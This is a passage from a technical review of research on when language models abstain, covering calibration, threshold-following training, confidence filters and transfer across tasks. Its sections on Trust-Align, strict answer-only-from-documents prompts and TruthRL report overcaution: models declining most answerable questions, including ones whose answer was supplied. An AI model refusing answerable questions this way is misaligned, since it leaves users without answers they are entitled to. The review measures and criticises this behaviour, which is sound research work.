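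On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions that the model answers from memory, the selector beat the filter but scored −0.012, worse than the zero it would have scored by never answering. The researchers had fitted its calibration on TriviaQA and did not adjust it for NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.85, the selector should have been wrong less than 15% of the time, but it was wrong 33.8% of the time.

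Some of those errors were probably correct answers. The study grades by string matching, and an audit of 150 responses found that 40 of the 62 marked wrong were right, as were all 64 marked correct. The researchers chose the sample to cover different kinds of cases, so these shares don't estimate the overall grading error rate. ChatGPT proposed the audit labels, and one person reviewed them while seeing the reference answers. The corrections barely changed the selector's lead on TriviaQA, from 0.0183 points to 0.0180. On NQ-Open, they raised the selector's score to −0.004, with an interval that includes zero.

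The grading may have harmed training more than testing. Penalizing a model for correct answers in unexpected wording encourages it to abstain, and TruthRL came to abstain on almost every question when trained with a rule-based grader.

### Averaging over every threshold

In *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Liu and colleagues had already failed to train a model to follow a stated threshold. They trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems, drew the threshold t at random between 0 and 1, stated it in the wording proposed in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, and set the rewards to match. The model refused about as often at every threshold. It refused some problems even at t = 0, where a wrong answer carries no penalty, so its accuracy often fell below that of ordinary training. Wu, Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to noise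 from sampling so many thresholds.

Their solution was to take the threshold out of the prompt. The model states a confidence c with its answer, and a rule outside the model withholds the answer if c is below t. The reward is what the answer would have earned on average over all thresholds. With payoffs of +1 for a correct answer, −1 for an error and 2t − 1 for an abstention, a correct answer earns 1 at every threshold up to c and 2t − 1 above it, which averages to

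c + (c − c²) = 2c − c².

A wrong answer has an average reward of −c + (c − c²) = −c², where c is the stated confidence. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is 2pc − c², which is highest when c = p. A model that is right 60% of the time gets an expected reward of 0.36 by stating 0.6 and only 0.27 by stating 0.9. The maximum expected reward is p², which rises with p, so this rule, unlike the plain Brier score, gives the model no incentive to become less accurate.

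The next table compares the trained model with GPT-5, which the researchers only prompted for a confidence figure. They trained their model entirely on mathematics. BeyondAIME is a set of 100 very hard competition problems. Calibration error here is a smoothed version of expected calibration error.

| Test | Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 29.1% | 0.715 | 0.632 |
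| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, trained for accuracy only | 36.1% | 0.786 | 0.560 |
| BeyondAIME | Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 39.5% | 0.902 | 0.177 |
| BeyondAIME | GPT-5, prompted | 68.0% | 0.706 | 0.160 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, untrained | 6.2% | 0.561 | 0.821 |
| SimpleQA | Qwen3-4B, trained to state confidence | 5.8% | 0.704 | 0.459 |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5, prompted | 43.8% | 0.838 | 0.098 |

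Discrimination on mathematics improved greatly without a loss of accuracy. The paper's broader claim, that a small model can surpass frontier models at judging its own uncertainty, holds for problems like those it trained on. On SimpleQA, GPT-5 did better than the small model on every measure. The small model's calibration error on SimpleQA was 0.459, close to Gemini 2.5 Pro's 0.451 but well above Grok-4's 0.307, although the abstract describes its calibration as level with both.

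Wu, Liu and colleagues set out to train a model that follows a threshold, but they built a confidence filter that uses a trained score. Coverage follows the threshold because a rule outside the model applies it.

### Keeping the threshold in the reward

Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, found that a model trained with a stated error penalty responded only weakly to it. They trained the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5-4B on hard mathematics problems, with each prompt stating a penalty drawn from 0, 1, 2, 5 and 10. Abstention rose by only 8 percentage points from the lowest penalty to the highest. When they instead trained five separate models, each on one penalty, abstention rates differed by up to 34 points. A model trained on a fixed penalty of 3.6, the average of the five, did slightly better than the model trained on varying penalties. The researchers suspect that the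 changing penalty acts partly as noise during training.

He, He and colleagues (2026) offer a more specific explanation in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*. They repeated the method that failed for Wu, Liu and colleagues and got the same overlapping curves. They attribute the overlap to GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation, the step that probably made TruthRL insensitive to the reward for abstaining. After this division, the threshold affects training only through groups that contain at least one right answer, one wrong answer and one abstention. Such groups were rare and became rarer during training. Doubling the group from 8 replies to 16 did not help.

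Dropping the division restores the threshold's effect, but a few high-threshold questions can then dominate an update, because the penalty for an error, t/(1 − t), rises from 0.11 at a threshold of 0.1 to 9 at 0.9. He and colleagues therefore multiply all three rewards by (1 − t)ᵇ. This factor is always positive, so answering still has a higher expected reward than abstaining exactly when the chance of being right exceeds t. Setting b = 0 gives the original rewards, and b = 1 gives those of Terven and colleagues.

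He and colleagues found that a model trained with b = 1 throughout could not tell the thresholds apart. This fits the flat coverage of arm C, where Terven and colleagues had also dropped the division. Removing the division is therefore not enough to teach the model to distinguish thresholds. With b = 0, the model learned the difference early, but its abstention rate swung sharply during training. They raise b steadily from 0 to 1, which gives a strong signal early and smaller updates later.

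As the threshold in its prompt rose from 0.1 to 0.9, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way went from answering about 81% of questions across eight test sets to answering about 51%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. At a threshold of 0, where it has to answer, it got 57.4% of the pooled test questions right, against 58.2% for a model trained only for accuracy. The training run went through 30,000 questions five times, with eight replies per question each time, which is about a hundred times as many replies as in a run by Terven and colleagues.

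Although the model followed the stated threshold, its average accuracy at a threshold of 0.9 was still nine points too low. The shortfall was largest on questions about obscure facts. Under the scoring rule that Terven and colleagues use, averaged over thresholds from 0 to 0.9, the model scored −0.107 on SimpleQA Verified and −0.048 on AA-Omniscience, lower than if it had never answered. A version with 30 billion parameters also scored below zero on both.

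He et al. compared their method with a model trained to state its confidence, with a threshold applied afterwards. With the eight test sets weighted equally, the model that states its confidence scored higher at 4 billion parameters (0.173 against 0.153), and the threshold-following model scored higher at 30 billion (0.188 against 0.146). The two models' risk–coverage curves were nearly the same at 30 billion. Each result comes from a single training run, and they chose their schedule for b after comparing alternatives on the test sets. They did not test a learned selector or a probe on an accuracy-trained model, which were the strongest filters in other studies.

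### The number in the prompt and the cut-off outside

A model that follows a threshold needs no second scoring step and no sample of checked answers. Whoever writes the prompt can set the threshold for each question, even through a service that returns only text. Following a threshold may also allow finer control than applying a cut-off to stated confidence. The model trained to state its confidence gave only figures with one decimal place, so cut-offs of 0.82 and 0.88 would release the same answers. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, the threshold-following model's abstention rate rose fairly steadily as the threshold increased in steps of 0.01, up to 0.95, which is beyond the highest threshold in training. That test had only 60 problems, with over a thousand samples of each, so much of the smoothness must come from the model answering a problem in some samples and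 declining it in others.

Mohamadi and colleagues add that a model can learn to stop before it has found an answer, when further work isn't worth the risk of an error, whereas a filter needs a finished answer. On their mathematics problems, the models trained on separate penalties scored higher than a stated-confidence model with a cut-off whenever errors carried a penalty. The team used these models in sequence, asking the most cautious first and passing the question to the next whenever one abstained. This got 89.97% of the problems right with an average of 1.58 queries, while a majority vote over 16 samples from the model trained without a penalty got 91.05%.

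Raising a filter's cut-off has a more predictable effect than raising a threshold given to the model, because it can only remove answers. A model that writes a new reply at each threshold may answer at 0.9 a question it declined at 0.8. An operator who sees too many errors on a new kind of question can also refit the filter's calibration on a few hundred checked answers. With a threshold-following model, the operator could ask for 0.95 to get 0.9, but only if the model can reach 90% accuracy at some setting.

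A filter also takes less time to build. Terven and colleagues' selector runs took 1.9 hours in all, plus about the same time to prepare the candidate answers. Applying a cut-off can help even without training the model for it. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the confidence that ten released models stated on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, and applied, outside the model, the right threshold for each penalty. With penalties of 10 points or more, every model's score improved, and GPT-5 mini's rose from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. All ten still scored below zero because their stated confidence was much too high.

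## Transfer to new subjects and tasks

Abstention that developers set up on one set of questions, whether through a prompt, a filter's cut-off or fine-tuning, can stop working when users ask different ones. The selector that Terven and colleagues calibrated on TriviaQA was wrong on NQ-Open more than twice as often as its threshold allowed. The Llama 2 models that Cheng and colleagues trained on TriviaQA ranked in a different order on Natural Questions. Both tests only moved between sets of short factual questions. Other researchers have tested larger changes, such as from a topic to its sub-topics, or from answering from memory to answering from retrieved documents.

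### Eleven methods on four kinds of question

In a broad early comparison, *Don't Hallucinate, Abstain*, Feng, Shi and colleagues (2024) adapted 11 existing methods to abstention and tested them on Mistral-7B, Llama-2-70B and ChatGPT. They used four quite different test sets: MMLU; Knowledge Crosswords, which needs several linked facts for each answer; HellaSwag, which tests common sense; and Propaganda, which asks which of 23 persuasion tactics a long news article uses.

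They score a method by its abstain accuracy, the share of questions that it either answered correctly or declined when its answer would have been wrong. The table gives the average for each of their four families of methods.

| Family | How the system decides to abstain | Abstain accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration | a cut-off on the answer's token probability, on the same probability after a one-parameter correction, or on a confidence the model states | 0.595 |
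| Training | a probe on hidden states, a separate model that judges the answer, or fine-tuning on refusals for questions the model got wrong | 0.576 |
| Consistency | an added "none of the above" option, or a cut-off on how many sampled answers agree | 0.553 |
| Prompting | a question to the model about whether its answer is true, whether it needs more information, or whether an answer it wrote without seeing the options matches one of them | 0.475 |

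The top three families are close together, but the prompts that ask a model to reflect on its own knowledge did clearly worse. According to calculations from the published scores, the "Do you need more information" prompt made ChatGPT decline about 44% of the MMLU questions. It would have got about 33% of those wrong, compared with 30% of all the questions, so declining at random would have worked almost as well. Feng and colleagues suspect that models judge their own answers poorly because they hallucinate and tend to confirm what they have already written.

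Each family's average partly reflects how readily its methods decline to answer on the hardest datasets, because abstain accuracy, like the truthful rate that Cheng and colleagues use, favours refusal when a model is usually wrong. Mistral-7B got only about 10% of Knowledge Crosswords right, so refusing every question would have scored about 0.9, but no method scored above 0.81.

Most of the stronger methods also need a held-out set, a sample of questions with known answers used to fit the cut-off or train the model. These include the two strongest of the 11, fine-tuning on refusals and the cut-off on agreement among samples. When Feng and colleagues fine-tuned on one test set and tested on another, abstain accuracy fell. It also fell when they trained on one model's mistakes and tested a different model, which fits the poor results that Cheng and colleagues got from borrowed labels.

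Fine-tuning could fail even without a change of subject. On Knowledge Crosswords, the fine-tuned model abstained on every question. The held-out questions were so hard that most of the training targets were refusals, and the model apparently learned how common refusals were but not which questions to refuse. Some of the cut-offs failed on the same set, because a cut-off is hard to place when a model is almost never right.

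Adding a document to the prompt also made some methods less reliable. Feng and colleagues gave Mistral-7B a page from a Wikipedia search with each MMLU question. With a cut-off on the model's stated confidence, the page raised the share of questions answered from about 48% to about 90% (calculated from the published scores). Accuracy over all questions only rose from 50% to 52%, while risk rose from 35% to 49%. The page may have raised the model's stated confidence whether or not it contained the answer. The page had less effect on a cut-off based on agreement among sampled answers, where abstain accuracy was 0.641 without the page and 0.652 with it.

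Feng and colleagues propose using other models instead of held-out sets. These models either criticise the answer or argue for a different one to see whether the first model changes its answer. The methods had the lowest risk in 9 of the 12 combinations of model and test set, but they need several extra model calls for every question.

### Refusing a named topic

A developer may also want a model to refuse questions on a subject it knows well. Vasisht, Kaur and Pruthi (2025), in *Knowledge Graph Guided Evaluation of Abstention Techniques*, tested this with harmless topics such as rivers, so that earlier safety training would not affect the result. The study does not measure self-knowledge, because the models refuse when the developer has told or trained them to, not when they lack knowledge. It does show how far a refusal boundary extends beyond the examples that define it, which matters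 for any kind of abstention.

The topics come from YAGO, a database that arranges concepts in a hierarchy. A model that should refuse to discuss rivers should also refuse questions about the Nile, which is a river, but should still answer questions about oceans or bodies of water in general. Vasisht and colleagues took 394 concepts and had GPT-4o write questions about each. They measured three things:

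- The abstention rate is the share of questions about the named concept that the model refuses.
- Generalisation is the share of questions about its sub-concepts that the model refuses.
- Specificity is the share of questions about neighbouring and broader concepts that the model still answers.

They compared five techniques. The plain prompt named the concept to avoid. The few-shot prompt added six worked examples with reasoning, three of them refusals. Activation steering changed the model's hidden states during generation without changing its weights. If a question's hidden state resembled those of questions about the concept, the method added a vector that pushed the model towards refusing. Supervised fine-tuning used 320 refusals and 1,600 ordinary answers for each concept. The last technique added direct preference optimization after supervised fine-tuning.

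The best technique on the published averages depends on the measure. Prompting and steering had abstention rates 4 to 19 points higher than fine-tuning, but their rates fell by 21 to 26 points on sub-concepts, compared with only 7 for supervised fine-tuning. The gap between generalisation and specificity was 26 to 47 points for prompting and steering and 10 for supervised fine-tuning. Vasisht and colleagues interpret the small gap as evidence that fine-tuning offers the best trade-off.

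Those averages do not all cover the same models, because the researchers could not steer or fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o. The next table averages the published results over the four open models on which the researchers tested all five techniques. The last column is generalisation plus specificity minus 100, which applies the discrimination measure of Zong and colleagues to topics.

| Technique | Abstention rate | Generalisation | Specificity | Selectivity |
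|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 77.5 | 54.1 | 79.3 | 33.4 |
| Few-shot prompt | 92.2 | 71.9 | 67.0 | 38.9 |
| Activation steering | 87.2 | 60.7 | 86.4 | 47.1 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 86.7 | 79.4 | 69.2 | 48.6 |
| Fine-tuning, then preference training | 63.1 | 46.1 | 85.1 | 31.2 |

These four models refused the named concept about as often after supervised fine-tuning as they did with steering, so much of the lead of prompting and steering comes from the weak results of preference training. Steering and supervised fine-tuning were also about equally selective, though steering let more sub-concepts through and supervised fine-tuning led to more refusals on neighbouring topics. A technique with a small gap between generalisation and specificity makes these two kinds of mistake about equally often, but it may still make many of both.

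GPT-4o with the few-shot prompt was the most selective system in the study. It refused 79.6% of the questions about sub-concepts and answered 94.6% of those about neighbouring topics, for a selectivity of 74. The effect of prompting varied widely between models. With the plain prompt, Gemma 2 2B refused only 25.2% of questions about the named concept, while Llama 3.1 8B, GPT-4o and Mistral 7B each refused more than 97%. With the few-shot prompt, Gemma 2 2B refused too many questions, including 77% of those about neighbouring topics.

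Fine-tuning lost little on sub-concepts because half of its 320 training refusals were to questions about them, so the model had already seen in training that a ban on rivers covers the Nile. With the plain prompt, the model had to work that out itself. On Llama 3.1, refusal rates under prompting and steering were 20 to 60 points lower for sub-concepts five steps below the named concept than for those one step below it. Fine-tuned versions refused about as often or more often at the deeper levels. Vasisht and colleagues found that at most 35% of the failures could be explained by the models not knowing that the sub-concept belonged to the concept.

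The ranking reversed when the refusal boundary became more complicated. For 156 further topics, the researchers combined two concepts, as in drinking alcohol in parks, and the model was to refuse only questions about the combination. Supervised fine-tuning now had the worst balance between generalisation and specificity. The gap between them grew to 42.6 points, and the model answered only 47.7% of the questions about neighbouring topics. Steering had the best balance, with a gap of 10 points. The fine-tuned models may have learned to refuse anything involving either concept, though the study does not test that directly.

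A program detected refusals by searching for stock phrases, and also checked for replies that start as a refusal but then answer. Its labels matched human labels on 93.8% of 934 replies, so small differences between techniques mean little.

### Documents that lack the answer

*DeclineCraft* studies abstention in retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search system puts relevant documents into the prompt and the model answers from those and from memory. The questions are about the video game Minecraft, and the searchable documents are pages of the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. Those pages contain the answers to 700 of the questions. Another 300 ask about things the wiki documented only later, such as copper horse armour, and for these the model should say that the information is missing.

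The researchers report two rates. The correct abstention rate is the share of the 300 unanswerable questions on which the model acknowledges that it lacks the answer. The answerable attempt rate is the share of the 700 answerable questions that it tries to answer. Neither rate depends on whether the answers are right, so the researchers report answer accuracy separately, with an abstention scoring zero.

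When asked how many armour points copper horse armour gives, Gemma 4 31B answered that the documents list only leather, iron, gold and diamond, which counts as a correct abstention. Qwen3 32B answered that copper horse armour isn't a recognised item and so gives no points, when it actually gives four. The researchers call this a premise denial and count it as a failure, because the item may have appeared after the model's information ended.

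Across 40 combinations of model and thinking setting, one round of retrieval raised the average correct abstention rate from 17.1% to 56.4% and the attempt rate from 90.6% to 97.3%. Both rates improved in 33 of the 40 cases. Documents about leather and iron armour apparently help a model notice that copper is missing, and they also help it answer the questions it should. Most prompts and training methods do worse, usually raising one rate while lowering the other.

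More searching partly undid the gain. When the model could ask for up to two more rounds of documents, the correct abstention rate fell to 46.4%, while accuracy on the answerable questions rose only from 68.5% to 69.3%. After one round, OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS 120B correctly declined to answer a question about the Sulfur Cube, a creature added after the cut-off. After further rounds, it found a page on the Magma Cube and answered as if the two were the same. Related text can make a model more confident without giving it the missing fact, which may also explain Mistral-7B's reaction to a Wikipedia page in the experiment by Feng and colleagues.

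The effect of step-by-step thinking also depended on whether the model had documents. Without them, turning on thinking lowered the correct abstention rate by 14 points on average over 13 models, and more than half of the lost abstentions became premise denials. With documents, the average change was less than a point, because six Qwen3 models gained 11.6 points on average and the other seven lost the same amount. A developer who measured the effect in one setting would have learned little about the other.

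### Trust-Align and Abstain-R1 on an unfamiliar task

The researchers also tested three models that others had fine-tuned to abstain, and compared each with the Qwen2.5 model it came from. Two of them, the Trust-Align models, had learned through preference training to answer only from retrieved documents and otherwise abstain. They declined about nine in ten of the unanswerable questions but also more than half of the answerable ones.

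Accuracy over all 700 answerable questions fell sharply, from 49.1% to 22.7% for the smaller model and from 57.9% to 24.5% for the larger. The published figures make it possible to separate the answers that training removed from those it changed. The table gives accuracy in percent, and the base model's accuracy on the attempted questions is calculated from the other figures.

| | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
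|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions Trust-Align declined | 395 | 401 |
| Base model's accuracy on those | 43.2 | 52.4 |
| Answerable questions Trust-Align attempted | 305 | 299 |
| Base model's accuracy on those | 56.7 | 65.3 |
| Trust-Align's accuracy on those | 52.2 | 57.4 |

In both model sizes, the base model scored about 13 points lower on the questions Trust-Align declined than on the ones it attempted, so the refusals were not random. But the base model would still have got about half of the declined questions right. Training also made the remaining answers slightly worse, which cancelled most of the benefit of dropping the harder questions. About nine-tenths of the fall in accuracy came from declining questions, and the rest from worse answers.

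Trust-Align declined more than 56% of the answerable questions, although the search system found the passage containing the answer for 91% of them. It therefore declined at least 47% of the answerable questions despite having been given the relevant passage. The benchmark also accepts answers from memory, but Trust-Align's training rule could excuse only the refusals where the passage was missing.

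A prompt can have much the same effect. In a separate test, the researchers gave six open models one retrieved passage per question and an instruction, taken from another benchmark, to answer only from the supplied text. The models declined 93% to 99% of the unanswerable questions and 33% to 78% of the answerable ones. With the usual prompt, they declined only 5% to 19% of the answerable ones. Some of the refusals of answerable questions under the stricter instruction were appropriate, because the retrieved passage contained the answer for only 46% of them.

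In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model of the same name to decline defective questions and explain what is missing, such as a definition of y in a problem that asks for x² + y. They first fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on 4,600 examples drawn from question sets in AbstentionBench, then applied reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, about 30% of which had no answer.

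Apart from a point for correct formatting, the reward depends on whether the question is sound. On a sound question, a right answer earns 1, a wrong one earns 0 and "I don't know" loses 1. On a defective question, "I don't know" earns 0.3, plus 0.7 if a second model judges that the explanation names the real problem, and any other reply earns nothing. Let q be the probability that the question is defective, p the probability of answering it correctly if it is sound, and r the reward for declining a defective one. Declining then pays when

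q × r > (1 − q) × (1 + p).

If the model can explain the defect, r is 1, and when p is 0.5 the model should decline if q exceeds 0.6. If the model is sure that the question is sound, it should answer even if it doesn't know the answer, because a wrong answer loses no points and declining loses one. The training therefore teaches a model to spot defective questions but discourages it from admitting when it doesn't know the answer to a sound one.

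Liang and colleagues built a test from the same question sets as their fine-tuning data. On it, the share of unanswerable questions that the model declined rose from 9.4% to 68.1%, while the share of answerable ones it declined rose only from 18.8% to 20.4%. The gains were much smaller on two benchmarks that the model had not trained on. On Abstain-QA, correct refusals rose from 30.0% to 40.1%, and refusals of answerable questions rose from 15.3% to 16.8%. (They credit this set to Feng and colleagues, but its format matches the one by Madhusudhan and colleagues.) On SelfAware, refusals of unanswerable questions rose from 82.3% to 91.4%, but they report no figure for answerable questions, so the increase could mean only that the model had become more cautious on all questions.

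On the paper's own test, a prompt with five examples, one of them unanswerable, produced much of the improvement that training did. It raised the untrained model's correct refusals from 9.4% to 59.2%, against 68.1% after training. The trained model also declined fewer answerable questions than the prompted one (20.4% against 23.2%) and answered more of them correctly (57.2% against 50.4%).

*DeclineCraft* independently tested Abstain-R1 with the prompt template it had trained on and compared it with the untrained Qwen2.5 model. The untrained model's correct abstention rate was 35.7% with the benchmark's ordinary prompt and 75.7% with the template. Abstain-R1 reached 87.7%, so about 40 points of the 52-point gain came from the template and the other 12 from training. With the same template, training also lowered the attempt rate from 75.9% to 73.1%. This is a modest improvement in telling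 the two kinds of question apart, on a task quite unlike the mathematics that Abstain-R1 had trained on.

The researchers nonetheless conclude that Abstain-R1's training, too, only moved the model along the trade-off. They compare it with the highest correct abstention rate that any of the other 40 configurations reached at a given attempt rate. Gemini 2.5 Flash without thinking matched Abstain-R1's correct abstention rate of 87.7% and attempted more questions (78.7%). That is a demanding standard for a model of 3 billion parameters, and failing to beat it does not mean that training achieved nothing. But Abstain-R1's accuracy on the answerable questions was 44.9%, compared with 49.1% for its base model under the ordinary prompt and 56.8% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

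### Why fine-tuning carried over in one study and not in others

Vasisht and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning extended best to sub-concepts, while Feng and colleagues found that it lost accuracy on new subjects. Models given Trust-Align's preference training declined to answer far too many Minecraft questions. These results differ mostly because the studies used different tasks.

The wording of a question shows whether it concerns rivers, and this is the same for every model. Examples of questions inside and outside the topic, including its sub-concepts, can teach a model which questions to decline, and the test questions follow the same rule. Whether a model will get a question wrong is much harder to see from the wording and depends on what that model learned. Cues that predict errors in one subject may be useless in another. An unfamiliar name is a reason for doubt in a trivia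 question, but it doesn't help a model judge whether it can identify a propaganda tactic. Trust-Align had a further handicap because the new task allowed answers from memory, which changed which questions the model should decline.

Prompts did worst in the comparison by Feng and colleagues, where they asked a model to judge its own answer. They did well when they stated what to decline, as in "don't discuss rivers", or showed the model examples of it. Even then, a prompt that worked on one model could fail on another, as happened with Gemma 2 2B, so prompts need testing on each model as well as each task.

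In these studies, extra caution transferred more easily than the ability to tell which questions to decline. Trust-Align remained very cautious on Minecraft questions, but it also declined hundreds of questions that its base model could often answer. Fine-tuned models readily refused combined topics, but they also refused neighbouring ones. A developer who checks only the unanswerable questions, or only the banned topic, would judge all of these transfers successful.

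These results don't show whether a confidence filter would have transferred better, because *DeclineCraft* did not test one. Feng and colleagues found that filters with a fitted cut-off also have weaknesses on new subjects. A useful comparison would be a filter on the base Qwen2.5 models, set to attempt 43% of answerable questions, as Trust-Align does. Even if it chose those questions at random, its accuracy on them would be about 49% for the smaller model and 58% for the larger, against Trust-Align's 52% and 57%. Matching Trust-Align on questions whose answers are not in the documents would be harder.

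## Asking for confidence against training it on graded answers

Models trained to abstain are sometimes better than prompted ones at choosing which questions to decline, for three possible reasons. The untrained model may already have information about which of its answers are wrong, but the prompt doesn't draw it out. Training on graded answers may instead teach the model a new way to estimate how likely an answer is to be wrong. Or training may leave the estimate unchanged and mainly make the model more likely to decline. Experiments on confidence scores help distinguish these explanations.

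### What a model reports without training

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, studied four Anthropic models with 800 million to 52 billion parameters, mostly before they were trained as assistants. On multiple-choice questions with lettered options, the probability the largest model gave to each letter matched how often that option was right.

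For open questions, "Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" used P(True), the probability a model assigns to its own answer being correct. Without examples, most scores were close to 50%. Twenty worked examples improved calibration but did less to rank right answers above wrong ones. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own answers before it judged one of them also helped. Answers that the 52-billion-parameter model scored above 0.5 were much more accurate than its answers overall, and this gap grew with model size.

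In one test, models looked badly calibrated after preference training. Dividing their raw scores by 2.5 before converting them to probabilities largely fixed this on three different sets of questions, so the training had apparently distorted the size of the scores more than the information in them.

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues are less optimistic about prompting in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024). They removed the options from MMLU so that models had to write their own answers, which GPT-3.5 Turbo graded. Token probabilities hardly predicted whether these answers were right. P(True) and stated percentages were poorly calibrated, and calibration did not improve with more capable models. More capable models were slightly better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, but the best prompted model was still far worse at this than the weakest model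 fine-tuned for the task.

The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. Kadavath and colleagues got their best results with up to twenty examples in the prompt, while Kapoor and colleagues tested prompts with no graded examples. The later study shows that asking without such examples is not enough, but it leaves open how far adding them would have closed the gap.

### Training a score on graded answers

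Kadavath and colleagues also trained a score they call P(IK), for "I know", which estimates the chance of a correct answer before the model writes one. They sampled 30 answers to each TriviaQA question. If 20 were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labeled "I know" and 10 labeled "I don't know". The labels therefore reflected the share of right answers, without the all-or-nothing cut-off that Cheng and colleagues used. They added a small output layer to produce the score and trained it together with the whole model.

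One version trained on trivia alone, and another trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, a test of completing story passages. Neither version trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The table gives results for the largest model.

| Test questions | AUROC, trivia only | AUROC, four tasks | Brier score, trivia only | Brier score, four tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
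| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python programming | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

After training on trivia alone, the score ranked arithmetic questions very well but was poorly calibrated. On LAMBADA, it was low for nearly every question, and its Brier score was worse than the 0.25 that comes from always predicting 50%. A developer could use such a score on a new task only after resetting the cut-off with some graded answers from that task.

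P(IK) also responded to information in the prompt, although the training questions came without added context. When asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, the largest model gave a P(IK) of 18%, which rose to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. On GSM8K, correct hints raised the score more than wrong ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

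Kapoor and colleagues trained scores that judge a finished answer. They used about 20,000 graded answers to questions from 16 benchmarks. MMLU was not among them, so their main results already measure transfer to new questions. They compared three designs:

- A probe, here a small neural network on the last layer, leaves the model's own weights fixed.
- LoRA adds a small set of trainable weights to the model, so that training can also change the hidden states the classifier reads.
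- LoRA with a prompt puts the task in words, asking whether the answer is correct, and trains the model to choose between "no" and "yes".

The probe alone beat the prompted scores on multiple-choice questions. On open-ended questions, the best results needed both the added weights and the prompt. Training also penalised the model for drifting away from its original predictions. Averaged over six models, this penalty cut the calibration error from 29.9% to 10.8% but raised AUROC only from 0.702 to 0.716. The trained score was much better calibrated, but it still often ranked a wrong answer above a right one.

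Kapoor and colleagues found that agreement among ten sampled answers gave well-calibrated confidence but ranked answers poorly. Zhang and colleagues later found that a similar score ranked answers well. Kapoor and colleagues chose their sampling settings arbitrarily because a search would have taken too much compute, and Zhang and colleagues used questions more like trivia than those in MMLU. Either the settings or the questions could explain the conflict.

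The trained scores generalized to several kinds of new questions. The LoRA score with a prompt did about as well on MMLU's social science subjects as on the others, although the training data contained almost no social science. When trained only on multiple-choice questions, it did better on open-ended questions than a probe trained on open-ended ones. On Yin and colleagues' SelfAware test set, the LoRA score was lower for unanswerable questions than the prompted scores were.

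The hardest transfer test used 62 easy programming problems, a type of task missing from the training data. For Mistral 7B, which solved 17 of the problems, AUROC rose from 0.66 with P(True) to 0.85 with the trained score. For its instruction-tuned version, which solved 13, AUROC rose from 0.47 to 0.70. Llama 2 7B also improved, but it solved only two problems, too few for its AUROC to mean much. Calibration improved greatly for Mistral 7B and became slightly worse for the other two. As with P(IK), the ranking of answers transferred more reliably than the calibration of the scores.

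### How few labels are enough

Kapoor and colleagues varied the number of graded answers from 200 to 20,000. About 1,000 were enough to beat the simpler baselines, and gains became small after about 5,000.

Ni, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment*, divided training into two stages to reduce the number of labels needed. The model first learns to predict how often 20 sampled answers to a question agree with its main answer, which requires no answer key. It then trains on a small number of questions with graded answers. As with P(IK), the model gives its confidence score before answering.

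The next table gives AUROC for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The familiar sets are the five whose questions appear in the training data, including TriviaQA and 2WikiMultihopQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles. The last column is the average over five sets not used in training.

| Score | TriviaQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | Familiar sets | New sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage stated on request | 0.702 | 0.650 | 0.672 | 0.671 |
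| Agreement among 20 samples | 0.902 | 0.554 | 0.736 | 0.702 |
| Trained on agreement only | 0.862 | 0.544 | 0.712 | 0.697 |
| Trained on 1,000 graded questions only | 0.688 | 0.762 | 0.734 | 0.773 |
| Trained on agreement, then 1,000 graded questions | 0.875 | 0.821 | 0.844 | 0.845 |
| Trained on all 560,000 graded questions | 0.890 | 0.840 | 0.862 | 0.858 |

On TriviaQA, agreement among the untrained model's sampled answers ranked answers better than any trained score, and much better than the confidence percentage the same model stated. On 2WikiMultihopQA, agreement was close to useless for ranking answers, perhaps because the model often repeats the same wrong answer. Training on 1,000 graded questions alone did much better on this dataset. The two-stage method did well on both datasets.

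Ni and colleagues report that the two-stage method reaches about 98% of the performance of full labeling with 0.18% of the labels. Random guessing already gives an AUROC of 0.5, so the method achieves nearer 95% of full labeling's gain over guessing, which is still impressive. But the first stage sampled 20 answers for each of about 560,000 questions, more than 11 million in all, and a second model had to compare their meanings. Two samples per question worked just as well in a later test, which cuts the number of generated answers to a tenth. The method needs far fewer answer keys, which require people or reference works, but more computation.

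Training on 1,000 graded questions alone did no better on the familiar sets than untrained agreement. Kapoor and colleagues' seemingly contradictory result came from a score that took the answer as input, which makes the task easier. The first stage also helped less in a larger model, adding 5 points to the AUROC from 1,000 graded questions with Qwen2.5-32B, compared with 11 points with the 7-billion-parameter model.

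The five new sets test generalisation less than they appear to, because their questions resemble the training questions in form and mostly draw on Wikipedia too. On MMLU, which is multiple-choice, the two-stage method still outperformed training on labels alone, even when both had all the labels. Ni and colleagues take this as evidence that a model's agreement with itself generalises better than task-specific labels.

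### The question, the answer or the model

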